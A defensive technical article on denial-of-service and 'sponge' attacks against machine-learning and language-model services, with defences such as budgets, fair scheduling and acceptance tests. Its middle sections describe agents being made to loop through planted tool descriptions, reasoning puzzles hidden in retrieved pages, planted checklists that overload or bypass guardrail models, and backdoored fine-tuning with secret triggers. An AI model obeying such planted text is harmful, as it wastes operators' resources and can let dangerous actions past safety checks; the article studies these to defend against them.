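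Companies that rent a model through a provider depend on the provider's settings. In 2025, the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a maximum for output tokens and a separate control for reasoning, which was either a level of effort or a token budget. The maximum is the hard limit. A level of effort is closer to an instruction to be brief, so it shouldn't be the only protection. Providers often change the names and exact meanings of these settings when they release new models, so it is worth checking how each model behaves:

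- Send a hard question with a low maximum and compare the limit with the number of tokens billed. This shows whether the maximum includes hidden reasoning.
- See what comes back when the model reaches the maximum. If the response is empty or incomplete, the application has to recognise this and must not automatically retry.
- Make sure that users of the application can't raise the maximum or lengthen the reasoning through their own requests.

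## Sharing capacity among users and limiting agents

Most services answer many people from the same machines, so one user's long answers can make everyone else wait even if each answer stays within the output limit. Limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent this, because a sponge input counts as one request. If each user may send 6 requests a minute, a user who gets ordinary 200-token answers can use 1,200 tokens a minute. An attacker whose answers are 30 times as long, close to the 31.5 times that Miao and colleagues reached, can use 36,000.

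### How delay grows with load

A server's load is the share of time it is busy. If a server handles one request at a time, takes an average of 1 second per request and receives 2,700 requests an hour, it is busy for 2,700 of every 3,600 seconds, a load of 75%.

Now suppose 1% of those requests, or 27 an hour, take 30 seconds each. The average rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.29 seconds, and the load to 0.75 × 1.29, or about 97%. If the server stops the attack requests at 5 seconds, the average is 1.04 seconds and the load is 78%. (This ignores the few ordinary requests that the cap would also cut short.)

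A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the server starts on a request:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S$$

Here ρ is the load and S is the average time per request. The wait climbs steeply near full load because the server needs spare capacity, 1 − ρ, to catch up after a busy spell, and this falls from 25% at 75% load to about 3% at 97% load. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a single server handles them in order of arrival, and that the queue has no maximum length and nobody leaves it. It also assumes that service times are exponentially distributed, with short times common and very long ones rare.

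A few 30-second requests among many short ones break that last assumption. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula allows any mix of service times:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where λ is the number of arrivals per second and E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. Squaring gives long requests far more weight. A 30-second request contributes 900 to that average, while an ordinary request in this example contributes about 2.

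| Situation | Load | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, allowing for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 75% | 3 s | 3 s |
| 1% of requests take 30 times as long | 97% | 38 s | 127 s |
| The same, capped at 5 times | 78% | 3.7 s | 3.8 s |

These are long-run averages. At 97% load the queue may take hours to reach them, so a ten-minute attack does less harm. A server that works on many requests at once also has shorter waits at the same load.

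### Charging for work

A token bucket can limit work as easily as it limits requests. Each user has a balance of credits (the "tokens" in the name, not the tokens a language model processes) that refills at a steady rate of R per second up to a maximum of B. Each request uses credits in proportion to the work it causes. If the balance is too low, the system refuses the request or makes it wait. In any period of t seconds, a user can cause at most B + Rt credits' worth of work.

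Suppose each output token uses one credit, and the bucket holds 10,000 credits and refills at 20 per second. An honest user whose answers take 200 tokens can ask 50 questions in a burst and then one every 10 seconds. An attacker whose answers take 6,000 tokens gets one immediately and, once the initial balance is used up, one every five minutes.

The operator can't know how many tokens an answer will use until the model has written it. It can set aside credits for the longest possible answer and refund what the model doesn't use. But if the maximum is 6,000 tokens and a user's balance covers only one answer of that length, the system would accept only the first of five short questions sent at once. Charging after each answer avoids this but lets an attacker start a hundred long answers before the first charge. A reasonable compromise is to set aside enough credits for an answer of typical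 length, keep charging as the answer grows, stop it when the balance runs out, and limit how many answers a user can have in progress.

The price should reflect which resources are scarce. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time, and a provider whose servers are short of memory can also charge for how long an answer occupies that memory.

Buckets limit users even when the machines are idle, whereas fair scheduling divides capacity only when there isn't enough for everyone. A scheduler such as VTC (Virtual Token Counter) counts the tokens it has served to each user and always starts the next request from the waiting user with the lowest count. When a user returns after a break, the scheduler raises their count to the lowest among active users, so that nobody can build up a claim to the whole server by staying idle.

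Suppose nine honest users and one attacker send requests at the same rate, but each of the attacker's requests takes 30 times as much work. Serving requests in order of arrival gives the attacker 30/39, or 77%, of the capacity. Fair scheduling gives the attacker 10% while everyone has requests waiting. The scheduler controls only which request starts next, so a long answer that is already running still needs its own limit.

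A spending limit applies the same idea to money, and it needs several levels. Suppose a company normally pays a model provider $4 an hour and sets a daily limit of $150. An attack that multiplies spending by 30 reaches that limit in 75 minutes and shuts the service down for the rest of the day, which is what the attacker wanted. If each customer also has a daily limit of $2, one hostile account can waste only $2 a day. The company-wide limit is then a last resort, with an alarm set well below it. The company should count tokens itself before sending each request, because the provider's billing figures may arrive late. With a six-hour delay, this attack would cost $720 before anyone noticed.

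Flat-rate subscriptions can cause a similar problem without any attack. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for subscribers, on top of limits that reset every few hours. It said some people were running its coding agent around the clock, and that one user had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation on a $200 monthly plan.

### GateDrain and fake identities

All these methods depend on knowing who a user is. If a service divides capacity equally among accounts, an attacker who opens 91 accounts alongside nine honest users gets 91% of it. The GateDrain study by Gu and colleagues tested this problem on the system described earlier, in which a device answers easy images itself and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud.

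The device takes 1.3 ms per image and the cloud server 27.4 ms, so the cloud can process about 36.5 images per second. In the main scenario, 50 clients each produce one image per second and send about 46% of them to the cloud, a load of 63%. The attack makes nearly all of an attacker's images go there. If Λ is the total number of images per second, μ the cloud's capacity, and $q_b$ and $q_a$ the shares of honest and altered images that go to the cloud, the cloud is full when the attackers' share of images reaches

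$$\varphi^* = \frac{\mu/\Lambda - q_b}{q_a - q_b} = \frac{0.73 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} = 0.50$$

With half the clients attacking, the p99 latency for honest images in the cloud rose from 166 to 1,737 ms. It then levelled off because the queue holds only 64 images, which take 1,754 ms to process at 27.4 ms each. Once the queue is full, the server refuses new images instead of delaying them further. The effect of an attack depends heavily on the starting load. At 30 images per second, the cloud could keep up even if every client attacked, and the p99 rose only 1.6-fold.

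The strongest version of the attack needs access to the device's model. An attacker who could see only whether an image had gone to the cloud still raised the share of images sent there from 46.3% to 88.5%, with at most 31 attempts per image.

The team's defence, Bounded Escalation, doesn't try to recognise altered images. It limits how many images each group of clients can send to the cloud:

- Every client has a bucket for 5 images that refills at 0.69 per second, 1.5 times the honest average.
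- The server accepts images from clients who haven't logged in only while fewer than 32 of the 64 places are full. Logged-in clients can use all 64.
- The server has a separate queue for each group and always takes logged-in clients first, though it finishes the image it is working on.
- An optional global bucket, shared by all clients who haven't logged in, holds 20 images and refills at 14.95 per second.

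If the cloud refuses an image, the client gets the small model's answer, which the device has already calculated.

In the hardest test, 25 attackers opened ten accounts each. Together, the 250 accounts sent 25 images per second to the cloud. The attackers could have sent as many from one account each, but with ten, every account stayed far below its own limit. Individual buckets would have let the accounts send 172 images per second, nearly five times the server's capacity. Twelve of the 25 honest clients were logged in.

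| Defence | p99, logged-in clients | p99, all honest clients | Honest images refused, clients not logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Individual buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Protected places only | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with global bucket | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

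Individual buckets worked fairly well when each attacker used one account, cutting p99 latency for logged-in clients to 252 ms, but they did almost nothing against 250 accounts. Giving logged-in clients priority protected them but made other clients wait longer than they would have with no defence.

Protected places alone roughly halved the p99 for honest clients, but only the global bucket made the wait short for both groups. Clients who weren't logged in sent about 31 images per second to the cloud, 25 from attackers and 6 from honest clients. The bucket let through 14.95 per second, or 48%, regardless of who sent them, so 52% of the honest clients' images were refused too. The 85 ms covers only the images the cloud accepted.

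Refused clients still got an answer, though often a worse one. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for honest clients fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss fell on the roughly half of honest clients who weren't logged in, so their accuracy probably dropped by about 8 percentage points.

In a separate set of shorter runs, a global bucket alone, with a single queue, gave logged-in clients a p99 of 97 ms and refused the same share of other clients' images, so much of the benefit comes from this one limit. The full design is more valuable if the operator wants to refuse fewer people. With a refill rate of 32 per second, refusals fell to about 3%, and logged-in clients still had a p99 of 76 ms under the full design, compared with 1,623 ms under the global bucket alone. Other clients went back to waiting 1.8 seconds under the full design.

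The team also varied the number of accounts up to 2,500, along with the rate and timing of the attack. The p99 latency for logged-in clients stayed below 90 ms, and the full defence refused between 20% and 52% of images from other honest clients. Without an attack, Bounded Escalation refused about 1.2% of images and raised p99 latency for clients who weren't logged in from 166 to 260 ms.

All of these results come from a simulated queue with measured processing times, one server and no network delay. The tests also assume that attackers can't log in. If a service let anyone open an account with a throwaway email address, attackers could join the protected group, and protecting it would no longer be worthwhile.

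Making accounts harder to obtain helps only if the attacker has to keep spending money or computation to use them. An attacker who passes a phone check once can draw on the account's quota for months. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) argues that the resources required should grow with both the number of active identities and the time they stay active. It proposes that every identity commit resources in every period, for example by solving a small computing puzzle before a shared deadline. An attacker then needs enough processors to solve the puzzles for all the accounts at once rather than one after another. Honest users have to solve them too, which would be a burden on a cheap phone. A paid subscription also imposes a recurring cost on each account.

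### Fill and Squeeze

Continuous batching gives language model servers some natural protection against long answers. The server works on many answers at once and admits a new request as soon as any of them finishes. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the serving program vLLM in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They found that LoopLLM, an attack that causes endless repetition, mostly slowed down the attacker's own requests. Even when 50 to 75% of requests came from the attack, honest users waited only about 3 to 6% longer for the first token of their answers.

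That protection lasts only while the server has spare memory. Each answer in progress takes up more of the key-value cache with every token, and Wang and colleagues designed the Fill and Squeeze attack to exhaust the cache.

In the "fill" phase, the attacker sends requests that produce very long answers until the cache is nearly full. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first one needs more memory than is free, the server admits none of the requests behind it, even shorter ones that would fit.

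In the "squeeze" phase, the attacker sends small requests that push memory use just over the limit. To make room, the server removes the most recently admitted request, discards its cache and later recalculates everything that request had produced. By paying for a few hundred tokens, the attacker may force the server to redo thousands.

The attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how full it is from the gaps between tokens in the responses to their own requests, because each token takes longer to generate when the cache is fuller.

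| Model | Average wait for first token, no attack | Strongest older attack | Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 1.8 s | 11.1 s | 36.0 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.6 s | 97.8 s | 104.5 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.3 s | 5.3 s | 16.1 s |

The plain requests ask for long output in ordinary sentences, so a filter for improbable wording doesn't catch them. ExtendAttack is an existing attack that prolongs a model's reasoning. The older attacks in the table ran on a fixed schedule that ignored memory use, and they still caused waits of several seconds. They don't harm other users until memory runs out.

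The tests on Qwen3-8B cost the attacker less than a dollar at typical prices, but the model ran on a single graphics card. Spreading it over eight cards provided enough memory to neutralise an attack of the same strength. Llama-3.1-8B also resisted, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its 8,192-token context limit and its tendency to end answers early. They argue that strict length limits are impractical because people now use models on whole books and code repositories. Running long requests on separate machines, as described earlier, avoids much of this problem because most requests can keep a low limit.

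Most of their other suggestions are untested, and each has a cost:

- A limit on how much cache one customer can occupy stops that customer from filling it. An attacker with many accounts can get round this unless there is also a limit for all untrusted accounts together, like the protected places in Bounded Escalation.
- The server can skip a request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it. Large honest requests may then wait indefinitely, so they need a maximum waiting time.
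- When memory runs out, the server can remove the request that occupies the most, instead of the newest. That would often be the attacker's, but it could also be someone's long document.
- Sending tokens to users in batches hides the timing that the attacker relies on. Answers then appear less smoothly, and the attacker can still attack blindly.

Reserving memory in advance can cause delays. SGLang, another serving program, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so its memory budget can run out while part of the memory is still empty. There, the LoopLLM attack alone made users of Gemma3-12B wait an average of 267 seconds for the first token.

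### Agents multiply the work

A chatbot usually runs the model once per question. An agent may run it dozens of times, because it calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next and often has a second model check each action. In their survey, Gu and colleagues point out that these calls share machines with other people's requests, so the extra work delays other users too.

The attack through tool descriptions in *Beyond Max Tokens*, mentioned earlier, exploits this loop. The attacker runs a tool that an agent uses for a legitimate purpose, and alters its description to make the agent call the tool in numbered steps and write out a long list of numbers each time. The tool replies with progress notices until the last step, when it returns the correct result, so the user may notice only the delay and the higher bill.

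In one experiment, each run of the model was limited to 16,384 tokens, but six tool calls could still produce about 98,000. Llama-3.3-70B went from 260 to 81,830 tokens per task and still completed 96% of tasks, compared with 98% normally. Other users' work on the same server ran at about half its usual speed.

The study then tried several defences:

- A filter for improbable wording had no effect. The attack text scored between 11 and 15, far below the highest scores for legitimate tool descriptions, which were between 39 and 94 depending on the model that did the scoring.
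- Asking the model to watch for suspicious behaviour of its own flagged fewer than 3% of attacks. So did two safety models that read the full record of the task. They look for harmful content, and a list of numbers isn't harmful.
- Limits on tokens or tool calls per session bounded the cost, but the attack usually still succeeded by using up whatever the limit allowed.

That last result, which the study presents as a weakness, is closer to a success for an operator, because the limit turned an open-ended loss into a known one. The operator still has to stop one tool from using the whole allowance.

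Retrieved documents can have a similar effect without any tool calls. *OverThink* (2025) hides puzzles in web pages or files that a reasoning model reads. The most effective puzzles, such as Sudoku, have many small steps that the model can check, because each check prompts it to reconsider earlier steps. When asked about a human landing on Mars, one model used 384 tokens with the original article and 10,624 with a puzzle added, and answered correctly both times. A coding agent building a blackjack game used 215 reasoning tokens normally and 9,693 with an altered instruction file.

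Filtering, paraphrasing and safety models were largely ineffective against OverThink. Defences designed for this attack can recognise its general-purpose puzzles, which an attacker pastes unchanged into many pages. But an attacker can instead tailor the puzzle and mix it with facts the user needs, so that a filter removes those facts along with the puzzle.

### When the safety filter is the target

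Many agents use a second language model, called a guardrail, to check whether each action is safe before taking it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, attacked the guardrail. Unrelated puzzles hardly slow a guardrail down, because it treats them as material to inspect. Six older attacks increased its output by at most 20%. The team instead planted text that looks like a safety checklist, with extra risk categories and demands for evidence, and the guardrail processed the checklist as part of its task.

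An attack text developed on one open model made eight other models write 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In tests with complete agents, delays grew by up to 18 times for an agent that operates a desktop, 36 times for one that writes code, 131 times for one that browses the web and 148 times for a group of agents. The group shared one guardrail, so a single poisoned document also delayed agents that had never read it.

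If the system lets an action go ahead when the guardrail reaches its token limit before finishing its check, an attacker can plant a long checklist to get a dangerous action through. If the system blocks the action instead, the attacker can use the checklist to stop legitimate work. More capable guardrails sometimes did worse because they followed the planted checklist more faithfully.

The choice can vary by action. When a check reaches its limit, the system could fall back on fixed rules that let an agent read a public page but require a person's approval to send money or delete files. It could also continue without the document that caused the overrun. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either arrangement. Separate queues for different customers' checks would at least keep one poisoned document from delaying every customer.

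### One budget for the whole task

If limits apply only to individual calls, an agent's total use can keep growing as it makes more calls. A task budget caps that total. The system creates the budget when the user makes a request, and every later step counts against it, including hidden reasoning, tool calls, retries, guardrail checks and any other agents that the first one starts. As with output limits, software outside the model has to enforce the budget.

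Suppose 99% of ordinary tasks use fewer than 40,000 tokens and the operator sets the budget at 50,000. The tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* would use all of it and leave the task unfinished. If the operator also limits each tool to 15,000 tokens, counting both what the model writes to it and what it reads back, the system can disconnect the tool at that limit. The agent then has 35,000 tokens left to try another tool or tell the user what went wrong. The operator should also reserve part of the budget for guardrail checks so that an attacker can't use up the tokens those checks need.

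Agents that start other agents also need a depth limit. If each agent can start five more, four levels below the first agent bring the total to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents, while two levels bring it to 31. New agents should receive a share of the first agent's remaining budget. If each one got a fresh 50,000 tokens instead, 31 agents could use 1.55 million. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes CORBA, an attack in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and keeps them all busy. A shared budget would stop this, but a depth limit alone might not, because two agents at the same level can pass messages back and forth forever.

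The same survey warns that agents that control a computer may start background programs with no stopping condition. These programs use no tokens, so the budget also needs a time limit, and when the task ends the system must shut down everything the agent started.

Storing results can save some of this work. If a thousand users' agents read the same web page, the system can summarise it once, under a strict limit, and reuse the summary. A puzzle hidden in the page then causes at most one long run of the model. Identical tool calls within a task can also return the stored result. An attacker can prevent reuse by changing the page slightly for each visitor, and a stored summary that contains planted instructions would reach every later reader. Guardrail verdicts are harder to reuse because the same action can be safe in one task and dangerous in another. The system must reuse results based on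 private data only for the user who was entitled to see them.

### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications includes "unbounded consumption", which covers overload, runaway bills and the copying of a model through mass queries. The entry recommends limits on input size, rate limits and quotas for each user, time-outs for demanding operations, and controls that prevent one user or request from taking too many resources. It also recommends limiting queued and total actions, monitoring usage and keeping a reduced service running under heavy load. It doesn't specify numerical limits, so operators have to set them from measurements of ordinary traffic.

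MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends limiting the number and rate of each user's queries. An operator who follows this literally would count requests and would not notice 27 computationally heavy ones an hour. For agents, the catalogue recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data has entered the model's context, for instance by asking the user to confirm them. This would interrupt the chain of calls in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but a legitimate task with twenty steps would also need many confirmations. The restriction would not help against OverThink, because the extra work happens in the model's reasoning before it calls any tool.

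## Checking training data and model weights before release

Gu and colleagues point out that tampering with training data or weights leaves nothing unusual in the requests for a filter to find. The defender therefore has to look for the fault in the data and in the finished model's behaviour, preferably before anyone depends on the model.

### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

The researchers behind the 2008 attack that padded spam with words from legitimate mail also proposed a defence against accuracy poisoning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called it "reject on negative impact". Applied to batches of data, it works like this:

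1. Set aside a validation set from a source that outsiders can't influence, along with a training set that the defender already trusts.
2. Train a model on the trusted data and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Train again with the same settings on the trusted data plus one new batch.
4. If accuracy falls by more than a chosen threshold, hold the batch back for a person to inspect. Otherwise add it.
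5. Repeat for the next batch.

Nelson and colleagues tested single messages instead of batches. They used training sets of only 20 messages, so that one bad message would have a visible effect, and averaged the result over five trials. The method rejected every message from the padding attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't detect messages designed to block one particular future email, because these hardly change the filter's accuracy on other mail.

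This check requires one training run per batch. A small spam filter retrains in seconds, but if each run takes two hours, checking 100 batches takes more than eight days on one machine. Larger batches mean fewer runs, but a small amount of poisoned data in a large batch may not change the accuracy enough to notice, and each rejection discards more clean data.

An attacker can stay below the threshold by spreading the damage over many batches. If the defender tolerates a drop of 0.65 percentage points, ten batches that each lower accuracy by 0.3 points will all pass and together lower it by 3 points. The defender should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed version from a trusted period. Rejection shouldn't be automatic, because legitimate data can lower the score too. A batch that contains a new kind of email may make the filter slightly worse on last year's validation set but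 better on today's mail.

### How large a drop has to be

Measured accuracy varies with the choice of test examples. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n examples, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 95% accuracy and 10,000 test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.22 percentage points. A drop of at least 0.65 points, or three standard errors, would happen by chance about once in 740 tests. A defender who tests 100 harmless batches at that threshold has about a one in eight chance of rejecting at least one.

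This calculation applies when the defender compares one model with a fixed figure, such as a required accuracy of 95%. If the defender measures two models on separate sets of 10,000 examples, both results vary, and three standard errors of the difference come to 0.92 percentage points.

Using the same examples for both models usually makes the test more sensitive, because examples that both get right or both get wrong no longer matter. Let b be the number of examples that only the old model gets right, and c the number that only the new model gets right. Accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, and the standard error of that figure is about

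$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose the old model makes 500 errors on 10,000 examples and the new one makes 540, so accuracy drops by 0.4 points. If b, the number of examples only the new model gets wrong, is 70 and c, the number only the old model gets wrong, is 30, the difference of 40 is four times the standard error of 10, so the new model is almost certainly worse. If b is 240 and c is 200, the standard error is 21 and the same drop could easily be chance.

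Neither formula accounts for the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so the defender should retrain a few times on the trusted data alone to measure how much accuracy varies by chance.

Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to a small category. If 200 of the 10,000 examples are invoices and accuracy on invoices falls from 95% to 75%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Comparing each category separately helps to catch such drops.

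### Robust training and data provenance

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also describes robust training, which changes the learning procedure so that a limited amount of poisoned data has a limited effect. One version splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. With 50 parts, ten poisoned examples can corrupt at most ten models. A vote of 38 to 12 would become 28 to 22 at worst, so the answer would stay the same. However, each model learns from only 2% of the data, and running 50 models on every request adds a lot of computation to a service whose availability the defence is meant to protect.

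Another version ignores the training examples on which the model makes the largest errors, on the assumption that poisoned examples don't fit the rest of the data. Rare but legitimate examples don't fit well either, so the model may get worse at unusual cases.

Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and how it has changed since. For data collected from the web, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher release a cryptographic hash. This is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Anyone who downloads the data can recalculate the hash and compare. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine learning operations, describes an attack in which someone takes over an expired web address that a public dataset still links to and puts malicious content there. Comparing hashes catches this attack. A matching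 hash shows only that nobody has changed the data since the publisher calculated it, so the check misses data that was already poisoned.

Provenance records also save work later. Once the defender finds one bad batch, they can pull everything else that came from the same contributor.

### Sponge poisoning

All of these checks look for a loss of accuracy, and sponge poisoning may not cause one. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues designed the attack for chips that save energy by skipping zeros. They assume either that the victim has outsourced training and checks only the returned model's accuracy, or that the attacker is one of many parties training the model together.

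Ordinary training adjusts the weights w to reduce the error L over the training data D. The attacker adds a reward for energy use on a small part of the data, P:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

E is an estimate of how many activations are not zero, and λ sets how much weight energy gets compared with accuracy. A plain count would give the training no slope to follow, so each activation φ contributes

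$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2+\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 adds nothing to E, 0.01 adds 0.5 and 0.1 adds 0.99. Many tiny activations can therefore raise E while barely changing the network's answers. Cinà and colleagues also tried the score from the 2021 gradient search for sponge inputs, which measures the size of the activations. Using that score made the active neurons stronger without activating more of them. Energy use rose by at most 1%, and in one test on photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 77% to 19%.

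The table shows results for the stronger version of the attack when the attacker controlled 15% of the training updates. Controlling 5% gave almost the same results. The energy figures are shares of what a simulated chip would use if it skipped no zeros. The "repaired" columns show the same networks after further training that penalises energy use.

| Network and dataset | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Energy, repaired | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, repaired |
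|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 75% | 92% | 77% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 69% | 89% | 71% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (road signs) | 77% | 97% | 86% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 71% | 96% | 91% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA (faces) | 67% | 98% | 56% | 76.2% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 63% | 98% | 56% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

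The attack raised energy use by 23% to 57%. On four of the six networks, accuracy either fell by at most 0.1 points or rose. On the other two, it fell by 1.4 and 1.8 points, enough to fail the test above if the defender had a clean model for comparison, but a customer who outsourced the training usually doesn't have one.

For the last network in the table, the maximum possible increase is 59%, which occurs when the chip skips nothing, and the attack reached 57%. There is also some evidence from real devices. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) cites a test on cheap phones in which sponge poisoning made the model 13% slower on average and drained the battery 15% faster.

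### An acceptance test for accuracy and cost

A model with sponge poisoning can still pass an accuracy test, so the acceptance test also has to measure how much computation the model uses. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a typical release process in which automated tests check accuracy and response time, and people then review the result. If the developers time the model on a graphics processor, they will probably miss sponge poisoning, because graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros.

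1. Calculate a hash of the candidate model's file, so that the model on test is provably the one that goes live.
2. Run the candidate and the current model on the same ordinary inputs, with the same settings and on the hardware that will run the system.
3. Compare accuracy, overall and by category.
4. Compare the work per input, using the count that suits the system, such as non-zero activations, boxes entering non-maximum suppression or output tokens. Record energy and time as well.
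5. Repeat the comparison with the inputs from earlier stress tests.
6. Release the candidate only if it passes on both accuracy and cost, and store the results with the hash.

Counts of work vary little between runs on the same inputs, so even a small rise is likely to be real, and the operator can set the limit mainly by deciding how much extra work to accept. Cinà and colleagues show that an attacker who knows the limit can lower λ until the model just passes. If the limit is 5% above the clean level, however, the attack can add no more than 5% on the kind of inputs in the test.

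The clean level is hard to know. It ranges from 63% to 77% in the table, depending on the network and the data, and Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer can hardly estimate it without training a model. An earlier version of the same network is the best baseline. Without one, the customer could get a rough baseline by briefly training the same design on part of the data. Checking each layer separately also helps. When te Lintelo and colleagues poisoned a VGG-16 network, the share of non-zero activations rose by 10% to 50% in every layer.

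This test will miss a model with a hidden trigger, such as the energy backdoor that Gu and colleagues describe, so the live system still needs a limit on energy or work.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If the acceptance test finds sponge poisoning, the defender can try to reverse it. Cinà and colleagues changed the minus sign in the attacker's formula to a plus and continued training, so that the network learned to produce zeros again. On the faces dataset, this brought energy use below that of the clean networks. It worked poorly on road signs, where VGG-16 lost 3 points of accuracy and still used 91% of the maximum energy, compared with 71% when clean.

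Repairing the networks took 100 passes through the data, as many as the original training. Fewer passes left them less accurate or still wasteful. Cinà and colleagues conclude that discarding the model costs less than repairing it, but that doesn't help a customer who outsourced training because they couldn't afford to do it themselves.

Pruning takes much less computation. It removes the weights or neurons that matter least, and many developers do it anyway to fit a model on a small device. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors, then pruned 10% to 50% of each model. Removing 10% of the neurons noticeably reduced energy use and delay while keeping accuracy similar. Pruning more of the model lowered accuracy, especially when they removed whole neurons instead of single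 weights.

The energy measurements are weak evidence, though. The team ran the models on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and some readings were zero because the models used too little energy for the software to register. Gu and colleagues cite this study for a fall in energy overhead from about 4 times to 1.3 times. A fourfold rise is hard to explain by lost zero-skipping on such a computer, and it is far above the ceiling of about 1.6 times on the simulated chip. Pruning also reduced the clean models' energy use, so a lower reading afterwards doesn't prove that the poison has gone.

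### SkipSponge

Sponge poisoning requires control over training, so te Lintelo and colleagues designed an attack on finished models that changes only the biases, the constants that a network adds to its neurons' inputs. Their method runs a small sample of data through the model (1% of the training data was enough) and looks for neurons whose values are mostly negative, since the next step would turn those negative values into zeros. It raises the bias of each such neuron a little at a time, and keeps each change only if energy use rises and accuracy stays within a set limit.

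On the same kind of simulated chip, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, with the largest increase on an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. On image classifiers, the increase was often small relative to the accuracy lost. ResNet-18 used 3.0% more energy on CIFAR-10 but lost 5 points of accuracy. When the loss was limited to 1 point, the increase was 2.1%. Comparing the model's accuracy with the original's on 10,000 images would detect either loss.

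The usual repairs for tampered models had almost no effect. The table shows the increase in energy use that remained after each repair on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Except for the retraining step in fine-pruning, the team strengthened each repair until accuracy fell by 5 points.

| Repair | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 32.6% |
| Random noise on the main weights | 4.1% | 32.4% |
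| Clipping extreme main weights | 4.2% | 32.9% |
| Negative noise on the biases | 0.4% | 32.3% |
| Clipping large biases | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| Pruning positive biases, then brief retraining | 1.9% | 31.6% |

The last three repairs assume that the defender knows which numbers SkipSponge alters. They worked fairly well here but not on the autoencoder, where the best of them reduced the effect only from 13.1% to 10.2%. None of them did much against sponge poisoning, which changes the whole network. That failure also makes the pruning result of Hasan and colleagues less reassuring, although they removed different parts of the model. A defender who prunes a suspect model should run the full acceptance test again. For SkipSponge, comparing the file's hash with one from the original developer is simpler than any repair, but it only helps if the developer is honest.

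### Language models that never stop

With language models, an attacker can target the length of the answer instead of the activations. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models for very long outputs, such as "Hello" repeated 16,000 times, but the average answer stayed below 2,000 tokens. They traced this to fine-tuning, the extra training on example answers that turns a raw model into an assistant, because models rarely write more than the longest example.

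One long training example was enough to remove that restraint. For less than a dollar, the team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on nine normal examples and one request for repetition whose answer filled the maximum length. On 100 new repetition requests, the average answer grew from 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the model could produce.

| Test | Without the poisoned example | With it |
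|---|---|---|
| Length of answers to repetition requests | 489 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Length of ordinary answers (WizardLM) | 321 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

This model would pass an acceptance test of ordinary questions on both accuracy and compute use. The stress-test prompts in step 5 would reveal the problem, as long as they include requests for repetition. A single poisoned example containing a long article, a block of program code or a recursive sequence didn't produce the effect.

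The defender can also search the fine-tuning data for very long or repetitive answers. This works less well if the attacker publishes a finished model, because the people who download it never see the data. The attacker trains this model on short answers without an end-of-text marker and ties them to a secret trigger phrase, which the people downloading it don't know. Gu and colleagues warn that the effect may also survive later safety training.

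### Flipped bits

A model can also change after it has passed every test. Rowhammer is a technique in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The program needs no special permissions, but it must run on the same physical machine as the model. An attacker may be able to rent space on that machine from a cloud provider. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which 31 flipped bits made an object detector about 20 times slower.

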